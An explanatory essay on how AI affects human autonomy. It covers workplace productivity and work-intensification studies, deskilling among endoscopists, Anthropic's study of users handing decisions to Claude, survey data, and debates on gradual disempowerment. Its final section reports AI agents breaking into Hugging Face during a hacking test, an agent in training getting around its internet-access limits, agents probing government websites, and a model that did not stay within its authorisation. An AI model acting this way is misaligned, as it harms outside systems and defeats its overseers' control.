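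To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with its level in earlier months, then adjusted for the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer's output rises by 30 per cent in the month she starts using AI, while output in the comparison group rises by 10 per cent. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18, an increase of 18 per cent. On their preferred estimate, AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, so it may explain much less than the whole doubling. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and if keen ones changed other habits at the same time, the 1.46 estimate is too high.

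The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller changes. They also didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards. The share of pull requests that made it into the product fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat.

Most of the extra output came from a faster pace. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The averages imply that a developer submitted roughly 1.5 pull requests per active day before the demand and 2.9 at the end.

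The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI tool reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Reviewers left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment. People could still reject a change, but in practice they left more of these decisions to software.

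These records measure how much people produced, not how free they felt. A developer who hands a tedious test to AI may have more time for work she enjoys. Managers' output rose the most when they took up AI, by about 86 per cent, perhaps because they could write code again despite having little time for it. But the company's leadership chose the target and how to measure it, much as Ford's engineers had done. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, so He and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound.

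### Does AI shorten the working day?

People may work harder with AI even when nobody sets them a target. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at the office two days a week and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require staff to use them.

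Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, found that productivity rose sharply, but so did mental fatigue and unsustainable hours. Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, explains that employees worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, or returned to jobs they had long put off, since AI could do them in the background. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ranganathan and Ye say people did this partly because they felt they had a "partner" to help with their workload. Willison had noticed the same effect in his own work and called the extra productivity exhausting.

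This resembles the autonomy paradox among BlackBerry users. But Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, so some of the longer hours may have had other causes, such as a busy year at the company.

A randomised experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. They did not take on noticeably more tasks or different ones.

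The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, but their recorded hours did not change. They presumably filled most of that hour with other work.

All of these results could be right. The Danish surveys, from 2023 and 2024, and the Copilot trial covered earlier and weaker tools than the ones Ranganathan and Ye saw. The trial also gave the assistant to individuals whose colleagues often did not have it, so nobody had much reason to expect more from the whole team. Everyone at the company in the Berkeley study had access to it. If AI lengthens the day mainly by raising what people expect of one another, a trial with scattered users would miss the effect.

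### What do AI users say about their autonomy?

Surveys of AI users measure productivity more often than freedom. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Thirty per cent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it, so about six in ten users reported a gain. Higher productivity may give people more control over their week, or it may only bring them more work.

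Some managers in the OECD's survey on algorithmic management reported more autonomy, but not all of their tools used AI, and the OECD did not ask the people they managed.

People may feel less in control of a task when they do it with AI. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) gave more than 3,500 people short office tasks, such as writing an email or brainstorming ideas. Those who did one task with AI and then another alone felt more in control during the second, but also more bored. A few minutes of an online task can't show how people would feel after a year in a job.

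People can also misjudge what AI does for them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The effect on speed has probably changed with newer tools. METR had trouble repeating the trial, partly because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they would now find it hard to give AI up, though they may simply prefer a better tool.

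### Can people lose a skill by using AI?

People become more dependent on AI if they can no longer do the work as well without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as they look. One measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

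Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared detection rates at four Polish centres in the three months before the software came into routine use and the three months after. They counted only procedures that doctors carried out without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for 19 experienced endoscopists:

| Period | Procedures without AI | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
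|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine AI use | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After routine AI use | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop also remained after adjustment for other factors.

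It is much less certain that the software caused the difference. The study compared one period with another and did not assign doctors to the software at random. The review points out that the season, the mix of patients or some other change over time could explain the result. For example, if doctors kept the software for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. Each period was also short, and all four centres were in one country.

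The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution about the Polish result. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, some recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on how much the software helps. If those studies are right, doctors may be risking their skill for a smaller benefit than the early trials suggested.

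Beginners may learn from the same software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with it later performed better than those trained conventionally. The comparison included only six doctors, so the difference may have been due more to the individuals than to their training.

In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 programmers worked with coding tools they did not know. About half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The trial measured how much people learned, so it does not show that experienced programmers lose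 what they already know.

If the Polish result holds up, endoscopists who have come to rely on the software are less free to switch it off. A hospital could still cancel its contract with the supplier, but its doctors might miss more adenomas until they regained their skill.

### Handing personal decisions to a chatbot

Outside work, people usually choose whether to ask AI for help with a decision. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that people were handing too much of their decision-making over to it. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

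They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their values. By this definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone does not in itself count as disempowerment.

A transcript rarely shows what a person really values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, and looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret:

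| Type | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

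A smaller Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a case the model rated severe would pass even if a person rated it moderate. The smaller model missed slightly more than one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

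Severe cases were rare. The most common type occurred in about one conversation in 1,300, though Sharma and colleagues point out that this would mean 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

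In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that they were right to believe people were stalking them. Other users asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating and sent its words unchanged. Some regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". These counts probably miss many cases, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it so. They also include some conversations that don't belong, such as those the model flagged for treating Claude as a master when the user was ordering Claude to call them master.

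In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. These users may not be typical, and they may rate a conversation before they know how the advice will turn out. For example, a man who gets a message that seems right to send to his ex-girlfriend will probably approve of it before she replies. If companies train chatbots on ratings like these, they may encourage behaviour that users later regret.

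The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Claude may have changed, people may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Anthropic has an interest in finding that serious cases are rare, and outsiders cannot easily check the result because they lack access to the private conversations. But few others could have done a study like this, and the finding about ratings is unflattering to the company's product.

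More than 100 experts produced the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) says the report covers risks to human autonomy. The report describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its answers without checking them, which is called automation bias. It also says AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

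### How much control do people want over AI?

In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 American adults how much control they thought they had over whether AI was used in their lives. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 per cent answered "not too much" or none, 30 per cent some, and 13 per cent a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, up from 55 per cent in 2024, and 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had.

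Seventy-three per cent of them would let AI help with everyday tasks at least a little, though only 13 per cent would let it help a lot. They may mind AI less when they have asked for it. In the February 2026 survey, 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries that search companies put above their results, a larger share than used chatbots, which people choose to open.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 31 to 55 per cent. Seventy-one per cent of all adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. These are fears and expectations, not evidence that people have already lost jobs or control because of AI.

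Americans also have little faith that anyone will give them more say. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. About two-thirds had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate it effectively, and around six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

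## Is the past a guide to what AI will do to human autonomy?

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from earlier technologies about AI's long-term effect on people's control over their lives. Some expect people to become dependent on AI much as they did on cars and bank accounts, but faster. Others think AI will remove the reason employers and governments had for giving people anything in return. Still others see AI as an ordinary technology that will spread slowly enough for people to adapt.

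### An old pattern, moving faster

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about national security, but one short passage describes an "erosion of control" in which people could hand over most decisions without meaning to. The process would sound familiar to anyone who has watched their local shops stop taking cash. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

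A company starts by letting AI write emails and handle paperwork because it is convenient, then lets it run projects, whole departments and supply chains. Competition makes this hard to stop, because a firm whose managers insist on deciding everything themselves falls behind. Work speeds up until people need more AI to keep pace. Eventually they lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching AI off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, since one without AI might lose to one that has it. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen, because each step is a sensible decision to save time or money.

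Most of the ways AI might reduce people's autonomy have happened before on a smaller scale. BlackBerry users answered messages at night because it was convenient, and then had more messages to answer. Swedes who never wanted to bank online had to start when the bank counters closed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the scale to change, because automation used to advance gradually and may now affect entire sectors at once. Charles Madison, a mechanic who disliked working at Ford, could go back to Dodge, but a bookkeeper could not move to another employer if they all automated bookkeeping within the same two years.

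The passage is an argument and contains no measurements of how fast dependence grows. It also assumes that a firm becomes more competitive by handing decisions to AI, which is true only if the AI decides well.

### Why employers and governments needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect competition to push people into relying on AI, but they think AI differs from earlier technology in more than speed. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. No AI has to plot against anyone for this to happen. Each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. They make six claims:

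1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that give them much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also supply the labour and thought that the systems cannot run without.
3. If AI supplies more of the labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the results may drift away from what they want.
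4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may be better at earning the rewards. A company that profits from keeping people scrolling, for instance, could use AI to keep them scrolling longer.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Firms that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that make them richer.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could end up unable to influence what happens or even to secure food and shelter.

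The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Kulveit and colleagues think this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour. Someone who buys a coffee can usually do so because somebody needed her work and paid her for it.

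Ford's need for workers led it to raise pay and shorten the day after so many had quit. If machines alone could have run Highland Park, Ford would have had no workers to lose and no reason to offer five dollars a day. The strikers at Flint also relied on being needed, or at least on being there, since they could occupy the plants because thousands of them worked inside. In Emerson's terms, workers would have no power over an employer that no longer depended on them.

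Kulveit and colleagues find little reassurance in earlier automation. When machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, people could generally move to other tasks that still needed them. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI may come to do that as well. The recovery of people who lost their jobs to machines in the past therefore doesn't show what would happen if there were no other human work to move to.

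Rising wages in the early years wouldn't settle whether the pessimists are right either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated.

Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. Governments that live off oil can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxing people's work and 10% from taxing AI companies. A general strike that cuts people's earnings by a fifth would cost it 18% of its revenue. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it 2%. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to act against a crowd,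 and a government with automated forces would not face that risk.

But the need for labour cannot be the only reason governments look after people. Americans over 65 do little paid work, yet they gained more free time over the twentieth century than any other age group. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that voting and the law can outlast the needs that helped to create them. They are not a full test, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country.

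The outcome could also be more or less severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, living on dividends or a government income, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. Many might not feel they had lost anything. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get by because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper argues that the loss could be permanent and even lead to human extinction. This is its most speculative part, since it requires every system to fail at once and nobody to repair any of them in time.

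### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that scenarios like this one treat people as onlookers. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both accounts describe feedback in which each problem makes the next one worse. He says neither allows for feedback that slows a process down. For example, if people blame AI for layoffs, they may strike or vote for new laws, which would make further layoffs harder.

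He adds that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of AI could change events long before AI does what people fear. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect grow strong enough to change how companies and governments develop it. He borrowed the name from the "technological singularity", a hypothetical moment when AI begins to advance explosively.

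Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could be stronger this time because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects any loss of influence to differ between countries, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

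These examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that resistance works. Jedlička accepts that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people already in power. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people will slide smoothly into disempowerment, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could end up disempowered after a struggle.

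Kulveit and colleagues wrote before Jedlička, but they had already given reasons why resistance might fail. Strikes and boycotts have less effect if AI can replace the strikers and consumers hold less of the money. AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grows. They also doubt that people can rely on one institution to correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would need to go hungry, but people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If only one country limited AI, it might become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

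The two sides therefore disagree largely about timing. People have the best chance of resisting while employers and governments still need them, but they may not be angry enough until later. Jedlička's best point is that people can act on fear before the harm arrives. History offers some support to each side. Belgian workers won the vote and then shorter hours while factories could not run without them. Swedish campaigners warned about the disappearance of cash for years before they got a law. Gradual losses are hard to organise against because they don't affect everyone at once, as when a bank closes its branches one at a time.

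Kulveit and colleagues want governments to act early. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more money it costs them. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

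### If AI is an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations may have to change how they work. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

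Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software that was meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

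In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They don't think a person should approve every decision, because either the reviewer would start approving everything without checking it, or the business would lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, strict limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdowns when something goes wrong.

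Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from Hendrycks and Kulveit in thinking that competition will often punish firms that hand over too much control to AI. Their main example is self-driving cars. Uber's self-driving unit had a reputation for carelessness, and the company had to sell it. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious. But Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies copied TikTok's reliance on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to stop them, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm.

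A gradual loss of autonomy is more like the harm from a social media feed than a car crash, because nobody can point to the moment it happened or easily show which product caused it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that markets and regulators usually keep AI under control, that protection may be weakest for autonomy. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about competition is strongest.

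Slow adoption doesn't necessarily protect people's control either. Payment moved from cash to bank accounts and then online over half a century, and some Swedes still ended up with almost nowhere to pay a bill in person. Narayanan and Kapoor write that workers gained autonomy and flexibility when owners redesigned factories around production lines to make better use of electricity. But at Highland Park, the production line took away most of the discretion workers still had. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to use even ordinary AI for their own ends, and they list worse working conditions, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the risks.

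Some trades have also adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. At the software company that asked its developers to double their output, AI was writing most of the code within a year and people were reviewing less of it, which is consistent with speed taking priority over oversight. But this was a single company in a trade unusually well suited to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they accept that people have lost a buffer they once had. Someone who got the internet at home in the 1990s had probably waited for computers to become cheaper and tried it first at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so not using them becomes an active choice. Narayanan and Kapoor still think people change their habits slowly. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered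 models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He has a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful, although he was arguing for slower development at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that hospitals, courts and company habits would slow the effects of even a self-improving AI.

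A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, applies the argument about slow adoption only to the economy, because a criminal who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its routines. The essay calls for resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and criticises governments for doing too little to build it. Slow adoption gives people time to adapt, but much of the American government has not been using that time.

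### How far the older cases carry over

The assembly line, phones, and banking and internet services differed in who gained control and in how people won some of it back. Some of what helped people then would probably still help with AI:

| | Assembly line | Phones | Banking and internet services | Would it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained control? | Managers and engineers | Mostly nobody, because colleagues bound one another through shared expectations. App companies gained some | Banks, payment companies and governments | At first, since employers and AI companies gain it. On the strongest claim, no human would hold it in the end |
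| Could people still leave? | Yes, while other employers were hiring | They could leave the employer, but not easily the expectation | Less and less, as cash and counters disappeared | Only while some employers and services manage without AI |
| What restored some voice? | Strikes and union contracts | Rules for whole teams, and laws on disconnecting | Laws on cash, notice and appeals | Strikes, while employers need workers. Team rules and laws, while governments answer to voters |

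In all the older cases, control passed mainly to other people or to shared norms. A shared norm like the one in the late-night office ends when people stop following it. But if AI systems at thousands of firms did the buying, lending and hiring among themselves, they could carry on after people stopped taking part, and perhaps nobody would understand them well enough to step in. There is no example of that in the history of phones and banks, so that history can't confirm or rule out the strongest claim about AI.

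People still run the companies that build and use AI, and a few of them could also end up with control, rather than everyone losing it. Kulveit and colleagues note that much of the existing debate is about this possibility. The past would then be a better guide, because workers and voters would at least know whom to confront. But an owner who needed very few workers would be harder to bargain with than Henry Ford was.

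People who refused a technology have usually depended on others to keep dealing with them without it, as the farm families who gave up the telephone did. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that parts of life may come to require an AI go-between, much as people need a lawyer to deal with the courts. A person could then refuse AI only by giving up those parts of life.

Sweden's law on cash offers a more hopeful comparison. Pensioners who wanted to pay in cash had little economic power, but they benefited when the government decided that the country needed a backup. Governments might likewise require hospitals and power companies to be able to run without AI during an attack. That would preserve some human skills and leave people with an alternative, even if protecting autonomy was not the aim.

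### Does restraint survive competition?

The gloomier forecasts assume that companies cannot slow down while their rivals keep going. This assumption was tested in February 2026, when Anthropic, which has long presented itself as a cautious developer, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An office worker makes the same calculation when she decides to ignore late messages only if she is so far ahead of her colleagues that it can't hurt her.

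OpenAI then paused some of its work even though its rivals had not agreed to do the same. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August the company said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Less than a week later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

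A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved the planned October release of its next model after safety tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

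OpenAI presumably lost money and time through these pauses, so companies can show restraint despite competition. But a company whose agents break into other people's computers has commercial reasons to stop them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI also paused because of dramatic incidents that it could trace to its own models. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an incident. Neither pause was a response to people becoming too dependent on AI.

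On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the easiest of the three for a company to adopt alone without falling behind, and that step would not slow anyone down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had argued that the proposals in an earlier essay seemed too modest for the catastrophe Amodei described, and in September he asked for more.

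Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. The next day Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access to it at first.

Fear of future AI has begun to affect what companies and governments say, as Jedlička predicted. His idea of a social singularity also requires that this fear redirect the industry, which has not yet happened. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that a voluntary halt between great powers would fail, because armies want the same abilities that make AI dangerous and neither side could check whether the other had stopped. They would prefer that countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any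 reckless AI project. Events in 2026 have not tested their argument about a halt, since neither the United States nor China has agreed to one. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November.
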